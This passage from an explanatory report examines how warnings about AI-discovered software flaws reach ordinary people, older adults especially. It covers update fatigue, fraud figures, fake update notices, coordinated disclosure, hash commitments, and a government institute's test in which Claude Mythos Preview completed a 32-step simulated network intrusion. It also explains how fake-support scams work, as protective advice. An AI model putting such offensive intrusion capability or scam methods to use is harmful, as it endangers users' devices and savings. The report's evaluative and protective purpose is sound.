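All of these findings come from years with fewer updates. The flaws that AI models are finding will bring many more updates, and Firefox's smaller releases already come out roughly weekly instead of monthly.

More prompts mean more habituation and more chances for an update to go wrong. Suppose that one update in 100 causes trouble that the user remembers. Someone who installs 12 a year has about an 11% chance of a bad experience that year, and someone who installs 52 has about a 41% chance. If people react as the iTunes users did, some will then stop updating for good, and a faster schedule will have left them less safe than a slow one. Smaller updates may each carry less risk, which would lower the 41% figure, but the maker has to keep that risk very low.

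People might habituate less to a single weekly prompt than the experiments suggest. Vance and colleagues' participants saw three warnings a day, and their attention partly recovered after a single night, so a week leaves much longer to recover. But people get weekly prompts from a browser, an operating system, a phone and 40 apps, so they see prompts more than once a week, and the ordinary notifications in between also reduce their attention.

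Households can reduce the number of prompts without giving up much protection, because one restart installs every update that has arrived since the last one. If the couple restart the laptop every Sunday, a fix will wait three and a half days on average and never more than seven, compared with 12 days for the restart they put off. That is still too slow if attackers are ready within hours, and a laptop that restarts itself overnight would do better. But people can keep up a weekly restart without reading any prompts.

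Software makers might also save their most conspicuous warnings for the few flaws that can't wait until the weekend. They would need to know which flaws those are, and Microsoft's ratings were a poor guide in Anthropic's Windows tests. A maker that stays quiet about flaws it thinks are unlikely to be exploited will sometimes be wrong. Warning about every flaw would avoid those mistakes, but people would soon stop paying attention. Making every restart shorter would avoid the need to choose which flaws to stress, and it would also address people's most common complaint.

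## What works for older adults

The couple with the laptop are pensioners, but a shorter restart would help a student just as much. Governments and charities still tend to give older people separate leaflets, helplines and classes. Whether older people need separate messages or just better ones depends first on what criminals do to them.

### What older people lose

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.748 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59% more than the year before, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

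| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $0.56 billion | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |

The oldest group filed the most complaints partly because it is the widest, covering everyone from 60 to 100. These people make up nearly a third of American adults but filed just over a quarter of the complaints from adults who gave their age, so they don't seem to report crimes more often than younger people. They lose far more each time, partly because many 65-year-olds have a paid-off house and a pension fund, which few 25-year-olds have. Of the complainants in the oldest group, 12,444 lost over $100,000.

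Nobody knows how much older adults lose to fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects fraud reports separately, recorded $2.4 billion in losses among people aged 60 and over in 2024. According to the Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), the FTC thinks the real figure could have been as high as $81.5 billion, about 34 times the recorded amount, because many victims are too embarrassed or confused to tell anyone.

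Almost all of the reported money went to people who talked their victims into handing it over. People aged 60 and over lost $3.5 billion to fake investments, $1.04 billion to fake technical support, $584 million to romance and similar confidence tricks, and $413 million to criminals posing as government officials. The FBI categories closest to a break-in through a software flaw are malware, ransomware (which locks a computer until the owner pays) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Together they cost this age group about $10 million, or 13 cents of every $100 in reported losses.

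That figure is probably too low. Victims rarely know how a thief got in, so some break-ins will have been counted in other categories, and the ransomware losses usually leave out lost files and wasted time. But even if every dollar that older people lost to "personal data breach" came from unpatched devices, which is very unlikely, the share would be under 5%. The figures also come from the year before Mythos Preview, though malware complaints from this age group had already tripled by then, from 45 to only 138.

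A warning about withheld cyber capabilities concerns a danger that cost older Americans very little in 2025. That cost may rise now, but fraud will probably remain the larger danger, and the remedy for fraud is to stop the payment.

AI also makes fraud more convincing. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $352 million, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise that AI played a part. The Senate Aging Committee describes how Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida, answered the phone and heard an AI copy of her daughter's voice, crying about a car accident. She gave a courier more than $15,000 in cash for bail and learned it was a scam only when she spoke to her real daughter.

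### More careful than their reputation

Some evidence suggests that older adults take certain everyday precautions more often than younger adults, although the committee calls older Americans highly susceptible to sophisticated scams. *Exploring Age and Gender Differences in ICT Cybersecurity Behaviour* (Branley-Bell, Coventry and colleagues, 2022) draws on answers from 576 people aged 18 to 82 in Britain, the United States and Canada. Older participants were more likely to say that they installed updates regularly, used strong passwords and checked links and senders before clicking. They were less likely to lock their screens, perhaps because a computer kept at home seems safe already.

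These differences were modest. Age predicted updating about half as strongly as confidence with computers did, and older participants felt slightly less confident, which reduced their updating a little. Only 14 participants were 65 or over, so the survey mostly shows that people of 45 say they are more careful than people of 25. It also relied on self-reports, and many people don't know what their computers are doing.

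Experiments on phishing emails have produced conflicting results about age. Of the earlier studies that Branley-Bell and colleagues summarise, one suggested that younger people were more vulnerable, another found older people worse at telling real emails from fakes, and a third found no difference. For extortion, people in their twenties reported nearly three times as many cases to the FBI in 2025 as people aged 60 and over. Much of this extortion was sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate pictures.

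AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, surveyed 3,838 adults online in the autumn of 2025. It found that 90% of those aged 50 and over had a smartphone, up from 55% in 2016, but three in five said that technology was not designed with their age in mind. The survey did not cover people who never go online.

Confidence in spotting online scams falls with age. In an April 2026 AARP survey of 1,077 Americans, 88% of those aged 50 to 64 felt able to identify them, compared with 74% of those aged 65 and over. AARP sees a skills gap that training could close, but the survey measured only confidence, and some doubt may be useful. People who aren't sure they could spot a fake bank call have more reason to hang up and ring the bank. Low confidence does more harm with updates, because people who are afraid of breaking their phones may leave the settings alone.

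### Where older people get their advice

In 2019 James Nicholson, Lynne Coventry and Pam Briggs published *"If It's Important It Will Be A Headline"*, a study based on interviews with 22 older people in Britain about how they learned about online security. The interviewees used the internet to look up other things but avoided it for security advice, so officials can't rely on a web page to warn people like them. They tended to ask whoever was available, such as a relative or a friend, whether or not that person knew much about computers.

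Older adults who wait for a headline will also take the lack of one to mean that nothing is wrong. Headlines about Mythos did appear in April 2026, but they seldom came with instructions. The instructions have to be in the news report itself, because few older adults will look for the company's technical post. Nicholson and his colleagues suggested television advertisements and radio programmes, which their interviewees favoured.

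A more recent study of health crises, by Ghenai, Wang and Moffatt (2026), found similar habits. Older people trusted sources they already knew and were cautious when unsure, according to a summary by Toronto Metropolitan University. The researchers concluded that older people need quick ways to verify information more than they need basic computer lessons.

Older people's worries also affect how they hear a warning. Frik, Nurgalieva and colleagues interviewed 46 older people for *Privacy and Security Threat Models and Mitigation Strategies of Older Adults* (2019). They found misconceptions about how threats work and often passive ways of coping, such as using a device less. Many of the worries were about who collects personal information. *Cross-Contextual Examination of Older Adults' Privacy Concerns, Behaviors, and Vulnerabilities* (2024), based on interviews with 43 Americans aged 65 to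 89, found that data collection was again a major worry, but these participants took more active steps, such as changing their privacy settings. Cybercrime came up repeatedly across scenarios, and participants thought they were more vulnerable to it than younger people.

The wife in the couple may already worry about crime but picture it as somebody gathering information about her. If so, a request from Microsoft to change her computer could look like part of the problem. A warning could address that worry by saying that an update closes a gap through which a thief could read her files. Both sets of interviews were small and most participants were volunteers, so they show which beliefs exist but not how common they are.

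In *How do Older Adults feel about engaging with Cyber‐Security?*, Morrison, Coventry and Briggs asked 19 older people in Britain to sort cards describing security precautions. The participants considered the precautions important but gave reasons for not taking them. Telling such people again that security matters would repeat something they already believe.

### Good news, bad news and numbers

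Psychologists have long found that older people pay more attention to positive information, and remember it better, than younger people do. Laura Carstensen theorizes that people who feel they have limited time left prefer to spend it on things that make them feel good. In 2014 Andrew Reed and colleagues combined 100 studies with 7,129 participants and found the effect reliable, at least in the laboratory. It was stronger when participants could attend to whatever they liked, as people do when they read a newspaper.

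The effect matters for medical decisions. According to *Testing a Values-Based Approach to Healthcare Decision-Making in Older Adults*, older people ask their doctors for less information than younger people do, decide faster and pay more attention to positive facts. The research organisation PRB mentions a study in which older people were more willing than younger ones to choose a pneumonia drug with a good cure rate, even after researchers described its side effects.

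This suggests that a warning about software flaws should start with what the update achieves. "This update closes the flaw" is good news, while an older reader may skip a sentence like "hackers could empty your account." Nobody seems to have tested the two sentences on older people with a real update, though, and other research shows that older people don't simply ignore bad news. *Age and adaptation* reports two studies in which people decided whether they would take part in risky activities, heard real reports about the risks, and decided again. The older participants were more cautious from the start, and they also changed their decisions more after the reports. A true account of what happened to somebody in the same situation may be more persuasive than a general statement about danger.

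A small experiment on update notices is consistent with this. American researchers showed four imaginary notices to each of 65 people aged 18 to 25 and 55 people aged 65 or over, and asked whether they would install the update, schedule it or dismiss it. Some participants saw notices about the danger, and others saw notices about the work involved, which said either that the update would be quick and save everything automatically, or that they would have to save their own work and perhaps reinstall some programs. Among the older participants, 48% of those who saw the danger notices dismissed all four, compared with 19% of those who saw the work notices. Among the younger ones, the figures were 37% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily explain.

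These percentages rest on very few people, 14 out of 29 and 5 out of 26, and the participants were only imagining what they would do. In a second analysis of the same answers, older people did not respond reliably to a more alarming or more reassuring version of a notice. But the percentages agree with van Bavel's larger experiment, in which advice worked better than a threat. The two age groups didn't differ reliably in how willing they were to update, which is further evidence against the stereotype.

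Postponing a decision may be more rewarding in old age. *What Factors are Associated with Age Differences In Intentional Decision Avoidance?* (2025) found that older people were more likely to avoid making a choice and felt better after avoiding it. A writing exercise made the choices feel easier, but participants avoided them just as often. A restart prompt that offers "remind me later" gives people a small decision to avoid every month. Turning on automatic updating takes one decision and leaves few later ones to avoid.

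Numbers can also make a warning harder to understand. In 2016 Stacey Wood and colleagues tested 201 people aged 60 and over in California and found that those who were less comfortable with numbers were at greater risk of financial exploitation, even after the researchers accounted for education. They surveyed people only once, so they couldn't show that poor numeracy caused the risk. Still, the finding is a reason to replace "18 of 21 flaws within six hours" in a public notice with "criminals can now use a flaw on the day the fix comes out".

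Lists of myths can mislead older people. In a 2005 experiment by Ian Skurnik and colleagues, participants read health claims and learned which were false. Three days later, the older participants remembered 28% of the false claims as true if they had heard the correction once, and 40% if they had heard it three times. They recognised the claim but had forgotten that it was false. Later research is less alarming. Briony Swire and colleagues found in 2017 that corrections did reduce belief in myths, but that the benefit faded faster in people over 65. A notice for older people should therefore say what to do and avoid repeating the bad advice. The hacklore letter, which lists six familiar tips in order to retire them, suits security professionals better than older readers.

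### Trained volunteers

If older people ask whoever is nearby, it helps if someone nearby knows the answer. Nicholson and colleagues tried this with a scheme called CyberGuardians, described in 2021. They recruited older people, trained them in basic online security and supported them while they taught others in their own communities. The volunteers mostly did this in informal conversation, so they reached people who would never have signed up for a class. They also set an example by changing their own habits, and said the work was good for their wellbeing.

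The evidence for CyberGuardians consists largely of the volunteers' accounts. It doesn't show whether the people they spoke to installed more updates or lost less money, which a council would need to know before paying for its own scheme. A volunteer who gets something wrong will also spread the mistake to people who trust her. That is less of a worry if she teaches only a few simple things, such as how to turn on automatic updating and when to hang up.

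Volunteers can help with decisions that written instructions handle badly. When an older phone has no room for an update, a volunteer sitting with the owner can help her choose what to delete. A volunteer could also tell the owner of an unsupported laptop whether to enrol it for extended updates or replace it.

### Help from the family

Relatives are the most obvious helpers, and many older people already rely on them. *Technology maintenance*, a study of older people with outdated computers and phones, examined how fear of data breaches affects how they maintain their software and how much they depend on relatives and care professionals. This help has a drawback that younger people tend to overlook.

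For *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), AARP collected diaries from 19 people aged 50 and over and interviewed 12 of them. Independence mattered to them, and by it they meant making their own decisions, especially about money and health. One man accepted that he might need support but added, "you are the driver." A son who takes over his mother's passwords may make her accounts safer but take away independence that she values more than the added safety. She may also stop telling him about odd phone calls if she thinks he will take her bank card next.

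Advising older people to hand their accounts to a relative can also be risky. In a survey of more than 4,000 people aged 60 and over in New York State, published in 2014, family members accounted for 58% of those who had financially exploited respondents.

A relative can give a lot of protection without taking control. Setting up automatic updates takes one visit, and the owner can press the buttons herself while the relative sits beside her. To guard against fraud, the family can agree on a code word to ask for if somebody rings in distress. The FBI recommends this as a precaution against copied voices. The Senate Aging Committee calls it highly effective but cites no trial. It probably works if people remember to use it. Sharon Brightwell would have had to ask a caller who sounded like her sobbing daughter for the code word, so families ought to practise.

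Some people would rather ask a chatbot than another person. One of the oldest participants in AARP's study said he now checks anything suspicious with Google's chatbot, Gemini, before searching the web. He can ask it at any hour without his children finding out. But a chatbot can be wrong, and if it told him that a fraudulent message was genuine, he might trust the message more than if he had asked nobody.

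### Stopping fraud

In 2025 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues, working with Reuters, sent phishing emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on the link. That is only about 12 people, so the true rate could easily be 6% or 18%. The test had no younger group, so it can't show whether age made a difference.

The Senate Aging Committee quotes a much higher rate, 54%, for fully automated phishing, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. It doesn't give the participants' ages, and the 54% came from spear-phishing, in which the sender tailors each email to its target, so the gap between 54% and 11% doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool. Even 11% is high enough to worry about, because a criminal can send a million such emails for very little money.

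Warning people in advance helps. In a field experiment published in 2014, Susanne Scheibe and colleagues phoned past fraud victims and warned them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant with telemarketing experience called and pitched them a mock scam. Some had been warned about that scam and others about a different one. Both warnings made people less likely to agree outright. The warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but it lost its effect over time, while the warning about a different scam did not.

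The result is encouraging for general advice because a warning about one story gave some protection against another, and fraudsters change their stories faster than officials can describe them. It also suggests that warnings need repeating. Jeremy Burke and colleagues (2022) found something similar with short online lessons on investment fraud for adults of all ages. The lessons reduced interest in fraudulent offers for at least three months, and for up to six with a reminder halfway through.

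Someone still has to step in when a victim is about to pay. AARP's BankSafe course teaches bank staff to recognise customers in trouble and talk to them. In a 2019 Virginia Tech evaluation of nearly 2,000 front-line staff, the roughly half who took the course reported saving 16 times as much money as the rest. Part of the gap may come from trained staff being better at noticing and recording cases, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. The training helps only customers who speak to staff, and many now pay by phone or through cryptocurrency machines. People aged 60 and over reported losing $257 million through these machines to the FBI in 2025, two-thirds of the total reported.

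In the FBI's Operation Level Up, investigators look through complaints for signs of cryptocurrency investment fraud and contact victims who are still paying. By the end of 2025 they had notified more than 8,100 victims, according to the Senate Aging Committee, and 77% did not know they were being cheated. Some were about to sell their homes. The FBI estimates that the operation saved victims $511 million, or about $63,000 each, though that depends on a guess at how much more they would have paid.

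These victims were of all ages and presumably had as much chance as anyone else to see the public warnings about investment fraud, but most hadn't applied them to their own case. Fraudsters work hard to prevent that, and often tell victims not to discuss the investment with family. The victim learned from one call about her own payments what she had not learned from general advice. Herley argues for concentrating on the people most at risk for this reason, and it is hard to see how an announcement about an AI model could do the same.

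### A podcast about Mythos

A few days after Anthropic's announcement, aiGED's podcast episode *The Most Powerful AI Ever Built, Cybersecurity Risks, and What It Means* explained it to people over 65. The host, Ginny, asks listeners to imagine a house with a back window that doesn't latch properly, which the owner hasn't noticed in years of living there. She says software has similar flaws, and compares Mythos to a burglar who could test every lock in America in a few minutes. Later she compares Anthropic's use of the model to a thorough home inspection before a storm.

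This is clearer than anything that companies or governments published that month, and it addresses both members of the couple. She tells frightened people that nobody should panic and that finding the flaws is good news if the repairs come first. For unconcerned people, she raises the obvious objection that they don't run a bank or a power grid, and answers that the same flaws are in their phones. Her definition of a zero-day as a flaw that nobody has found is slightly wrong, because a criminal may already know of it.

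Ginny ends by asking listeners, as homework, to check for updates on their phone, tablet and computer and install them. She admits that everybody presses "remind me later", and says the job takes about ten minutes. Listeners are given one thing to do and told how long it takes, by somebody they know who is talking about people like herself. The research gives good reasons to expect this to work, although nobody knows how many listeners installed the updates.

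She introduces Mythos seven minutes into the episode but doesn't set the homework until 22 minutes, after recommending a cooking app and a recipe. Anyone who switched off when she said their savings might be at risk would have missed the remedy. She also doesn't say where to find the updates or mention automatic updating, so listeners who do the homework will have to do it again next month.

Ginny uses Anthropic's Claude on the show and calls the company's decision to withhold Mythos "beyond responsible", which sceptics would dispute. The homework is sound either way. A more serious gap is that she doesn't explain how to tell a real update alert from a fake one, though she tells listeners that she has been getting many more alerts lately and asks them to pay attention to theirs.

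### Fake update notices

A fake update pop-up with a phone number is the first step in a technical-support fraud. The "technician" who answers asks for remote control of the computer, then claims to have found hackers in the victim's bank account. Another caller, posing as the bank or the government, tells the victim to move the money somewhere safe. Sometimes a courier comes to the door to collect it. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about couriers who collected gold or cash, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint.

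People aged 60 and over filed 45% of all complaints about fake technical support and suffered nearly half of the losses. News about Mythos makes the fraudster's story easier to believe, because the victim has already read that an AI can break into Windows. Criminals could copy the slogan of a public "update now" campaign, and their copies would work better as the campaign became more familiar.

People can't protect themselves by checking how a notice looks. In 2025 the security firm Huntress described websites that filled the whole screen with a convincing imitation of a Windows update. The sites told visitors to press a few keys to finish the update, which pasted and ran the criminals' command. Spelling mistakes used to reveal such pages as fake, but AI has largely removed them.

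The safest method is to ignore the notice and look for the update in the device's own settings, through the menus Meredith listed in her column. Any waiting update will appear there, and if there isn't one, the notice can be closed. Someone who does this every time never needs to decide whether a pop-up is genuine. This habit also protects her from a caller who says her computer needs an urgent update, since she can hang up and look.

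A few signs show for certain that a message is fake. Microsoft says its genuine error and warning messages never include a phone number. No real update asks the owner to let a stranger control the computer, to paste in a command, or to buy gift cards. If a page fills the screen and won't close, the owner can turn the computer off with the power button.

Microsoft now charges $30 for some Windows 10 updates, so older people can't rely on the otherwise excellent rule that a real update never costs money. A fraudster can ask for $30 and sound plausible. The genuine offer also appears under Windows Update in the settings, so people can still check there. Officials who write to owners of Windows 10 computers could help by leaving out links and phone numbers and telling them which menu to open. Then any message about updates that includes a phone number can't have come from those officials.

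## How to be believed about a danger that cannot be shown

People can check their settings to confirm that an update exists, but they can't check a claim that an AI model has found thousands of flaws in the software they use, because publishing the flaws as proof would help criminals exploit them. Companies and governments therefore have to ask people to believe them before they can show their evidence. Security researchers faced this problem long before AI models could find flaws, and have worked out several partial answers.

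### Asking people to patch on trust

Security researchers once argued bitterly about whether to publish software flaws immediately. Those who did complained that software makers ignored private reports. The makers wanted researchers to keep quiet until a flaw was fixed, which might never happen. Coordinated disclosure settled most of the dispute by giving the makers a deadline, often 90 days, after which the researcher could publish.

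A case from 2008 shows what this arrangement requires of the public. Early that year Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns a bank's web address into the number of the computer to contact. When a customer typed the address, her internet provider's server sent a query to the directory and accepted the first reply with the right reference number out of 65,536 possibilities. A criminal could send forged replies with guessed numbers. But if the real reply arrived first, the server stored it, often for a day, and the criminal had to wait before trying again.

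Kaminsky saw that the criminal could avoid the wait by asking about invented addresses at the same bank, since each one started a new race. The criminal's forged replies could include a false location for the whole bank, and he could win within seconds. Customers who typed the bank's address correctly would then reach his copy of the site, with at most a connection warning to alert them.

Kaminsky told the engineers who maintained the main DNS programs about the flaw, and 16 people met at Microsoft's headquarters in March to plan a fix. Competing companies released their fixes together on 8 July. The fix made servers send each question from a randomly chosen channel, so a forger had to guess the channel as well as the question's ID number. This precaution was already well known, so people who compared the old and new software could see what had changed without learning which attack it prevented.

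Kaminsky then asked the world to install the fix without knowing why. He promised to explain everything at a conference on 6 August, asked other researchers not to speculate until then, and put a button on his website that let anyone test whether their provider was protected. Some experts suspected him of presenting an old problem as new to promote his talk. He explained the flaw by telephone to two of them, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, and both said publicly that he was right.

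The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German researcher, published a guess that was nearly correct. Ptacek's company then posted, apparently by mistake, a full explanation it had prepared in advance. It removed the post quickly, but copies had already spread. "Patch. Today. Now. Yes, stay late," Kaminsky wrote. Attack code appeared in a public hacking toolkit within days, and by the end of the month attackers had misdirected traffic through an AT&T server in Texas.

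Even a short delay helped. In the first days, more than four in five of the people who pressed Kaminsky's button had an unprotected server, and by 24 July only about half did. These people had chosen to test themselves, so the figures are weak evidence about everyone else. Households mostly had to wait for their providers. Some installed Microsoft's part of the fix on trust, as officials asked, but saw no benefit and lost their internet connection because the fix clashed with ZoneAlarm, a popular security program.

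Kaminsky's warning still had much that the announcements of 2026 lacked. He named the system at risk, had a fix ready, gave a test that anyone could run and set a date for his proof. But his plan relied on experts needing weeks to work out the attack from a few hints. Models can now turn a published fix into an exploit within hours, which makes such a plan much riskier, so a company today would do better to get most devices updated before it says where the flaw was.

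### What a hash proves

Anthropic also promised to give its proof later, and added a way to hold itself to that promise. On 7 April Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify, and published 15 cryptographic commitments. Each was a hash, a string of 56 letters and digits calculated from a document by a standard formula. Changing one comma in the document produces a completely different string. Nobody can work out the document from the string, and nobody knows how to write a second document that gives the same string.

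Scientists once used anagrams to record a discovery before revealing it. In 1610 Galileo sent out a jumble of letters, which he later unscrambled into a Latin sentence saying he had seen that Saturn was triple. The anagram kept others from stealing the discovery and proved when he had made the claim, but it couldn't show that the claim was true. Saturn isn't triple, and what Galileo had seen through his poor telescope was its rings.

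A hash also can't show readers what is in a document. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the files behind their hashes were empty. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that Anthropic had it on 7 April, but an expert still has to test whether the exploit in it works. The hash can't show whether the model found the flaw without human help, and the 15 hashes are no evidence of the thousands of other flaws. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of hundreds of guesses and release only the correct ones. Anthropic ruled that out by promising to release all 15 documents, each within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw it reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

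One of the 15 hashes stands for a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and the couple with the laptop would care much more about that than about the hash. The hashes are useful to journalists, who can ask for the documents when the deadline comes. A company benefits from publishing hashes only if somebody does ask and the company tells the public the result as prominently as it gave the warning.

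### Letting an outsider test the model

An outside tester can report sooner. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tested Claude Mythos Preview itself and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On the institute's expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

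The testers also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which they estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model. It failed on a second network, modelled on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part, so we can't infer much from the failure about its skill with industrial machines.

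The simulated networks had no security staff watching, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. A press officer at Anthropic would probably have left out that uncertainty, and including it makes the finding about weakly defended networks easier to believe.

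The institute did not check Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws in widely used software. Its tests used networks built for testing, so they don't show how easily the model could break into a home laptop. It can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. Its advice, like that of most public bodies in 2026, was for organisations.

Without access to a withheld model, even independent experts can add little. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected scientists' comments for journalists. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, saw a real risk to public safety, but noted that the information released did not show how likely this model was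 to cause harm.

### Showing the result and hiding the method

Some claims allow a better test. If a company says it can break a certain code, a stranger can encrypt a message with it and ask the company to read it. If the company succeeds, it has proved its claim without revealing its method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, compares how easily outsiders can check two results that Anthropic published in July. One was a full attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. It runs in a few hours, so anyone can run the code to see whether it works. The other only speeds up an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and is much harder for outsiders to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts still have to check that the theorem it proves is the intended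 one.

Cryptographers also have a more general tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues used it to prove that real programs, including the encryption software OpenSSL, contained known flaws, without revealing the input that triggered them. The method takes a lot of computing even for one flaw, and the proof has to name the program, which tells attackers where to look. An AI company might still use it for a few of its most important findings.

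Publishing the details of a flaw after it is fixed remains the fullest proof, but also the slowest. Mozilla's 271 repaired flaws supplied this proof for Mythos. At the patching speeds that Nappa and colleagues measured, publishing 27 days after a fix would still expose half of the vulnerable computers, even for programs that update themselves silently.

All these methods persuade experts first. The couple will hear that an expert is satisfied and will have to decide whether to believe that expert.

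### Whom people believe

In November and December 2025 Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, weighted to match the census. According to Tokenfeed, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. More than 70% supported government regulation, with little difference between the parties. The low trust figure is awkward for Anthropic, which is some reason to accept it.

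Newer polling doesn't suggest that the warnings of 2026 increased trust. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, so older adults are more trusting on average, and 41% of those under 30 had no trust at all. Gallup asked about businesses in general, so its 27% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 15%.

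Neither survey asked whether people believe a company that calls its own product dangerous. Someone might not trust a tobacco company to set health policy and still believe it when it says that cigarettes kill. In 1966 Elaine Walster and two colleagues showed that a convicted criminal could be very persuasive when he argued for tougher courts, since he had nothing to gain by it, but was much less persuasive when he argued for lenient ones. An AI company that withholds a model would like people to think it has nothing to gain from its warning, but some sceptics think the warning is an advertisement.

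People rate other messengers far more highly. In a Gallup poll in late 2024, 76% of Americans rated the honesty of nurses highly, compared with 23% for bankers and 8% for members of Congress. In a Pew survey the same autumn, 76% had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. These ratings measure perceived character, so a high rating doesn't make nurses the right people to announce software flaws.

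In 2016 Elissa Redmiles and colleagues published interviews with 25 people about where they got advice on protecting themselves. People judged advice about physical safety, such as locking doors, on its merits. They mostly couldn't do this with advice about computers, so they judged the source instead. They accepted advice from IT staff at work, relatives who knew about computers, and news reports. One reason they gave for rejecting advice was too much marketing. A warning that is half benchmark scores invites the same reaction.

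A 1951 experiment suggests that the source of a message matters most at first. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. One article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Students were much more likely to change their minds when they trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had gone, apparently because they remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Distrust of a company may therefore matter less when it warns about the distant future. It matters more when the warning is about a software update, because people need to act within days, while they still remember who told them.

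The company that built the model knows the most about it, so it has to explain the danger itself. It can do what Kaminsky did with his sceptics and show the evidence privately, before the announcement, to people the public already listens to. For the couple, those would be Microsoft for the laptop, their bank for the savings, and a newspaper or broadcaster for the news that something has happened. Each would need the details early enough to check them and write its own instructions. This lets more people in on the secret, and a briefed sceptic's company did leak the DNS flaw. But a bank or broadcaster needs to know only what customers should do, so the AI company can brief it without giving it an exploit to leak.

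### How people read uncertainty

A careful warning has to admit what its author doesn't know, and officials often fear that this will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts such as the British unemployment rate or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and others were told in words that the true number might be somewhat higher or lower.

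People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a numerical range or in words. The range reduced their trust in the number slightly, if at all, and barely affected their trust in the source. The verbal statement reduced both more. Van der Bles and colleagues concluded that communicators can be open about uncertainty, preferably in numbers. Their figures came from official statistics with an established margin of error, and they measured only trust, so the results are a rough guide at best for a company that is guessing about a new model. They do suggest that being open about uncertainty reduces trust less than officials suppose.

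Words for probability have long been misunderstood. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the report, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior official took the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

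David Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same problem with the United Nations' climate reports, in which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. Readers in 24 countries took such phrases to mean chances closer to even odds. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

A phrase for probability can also encourage or discourage action. In an experiment by Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999), people decided whether to recommend a migraine treatment to a friend. When they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, about nine in ten recommended it. When they read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help, about a third did, although people assign the two phrases similar probabilities. People also tend to take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome it describes is worse.

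In August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Inside the company, this meant that staff couldn't show the model was below the threshold, so they began to treat it as though it might be above. To people outside, the statement fits any chance from 1% to 99%. The wife could easily take it to mean "probably", because it points towards the thing happening and the possible outcome is grave. Her husband could take it as a formality, because he has heard police and ministers say that they can't rule things out, usually about things that then didn't happen. Both are fair readings of what OpenAI wrote.

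OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, so the wife's reading would have served better. But the phrase would have been equally correct if the model had fallen far short, so nobody can tell from a record of such statements whether the company judges these things well. If its staff thought in August that Astra had probably crossed the line, they could have written "we think there is roughly a three in four chance, and we expect to know by early September". OpenAI would have had to say that the figure was a judgement, and could have added the word "probably" for readers less comfortable with numbers.

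The uncertainty concerned only the model's rating. OpenAI could still have told people, without any hedging, to install their updates.

### The December warnings about encryption

All of these difficulties arose at once in the first week of December 2026. Encryption uses mathematics to scramble what a phone sends to a bank, so that anyone who intercepts it sees nonsense. Paoletto (2026) told Newsweek's readers in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that encryption also protects their passwords, calls and home wifi.

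Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that the company had published its July results openly because they affected no system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic openly published another result, a theoretical attack on some of the new "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Independent experts said the attack wasn't practical.

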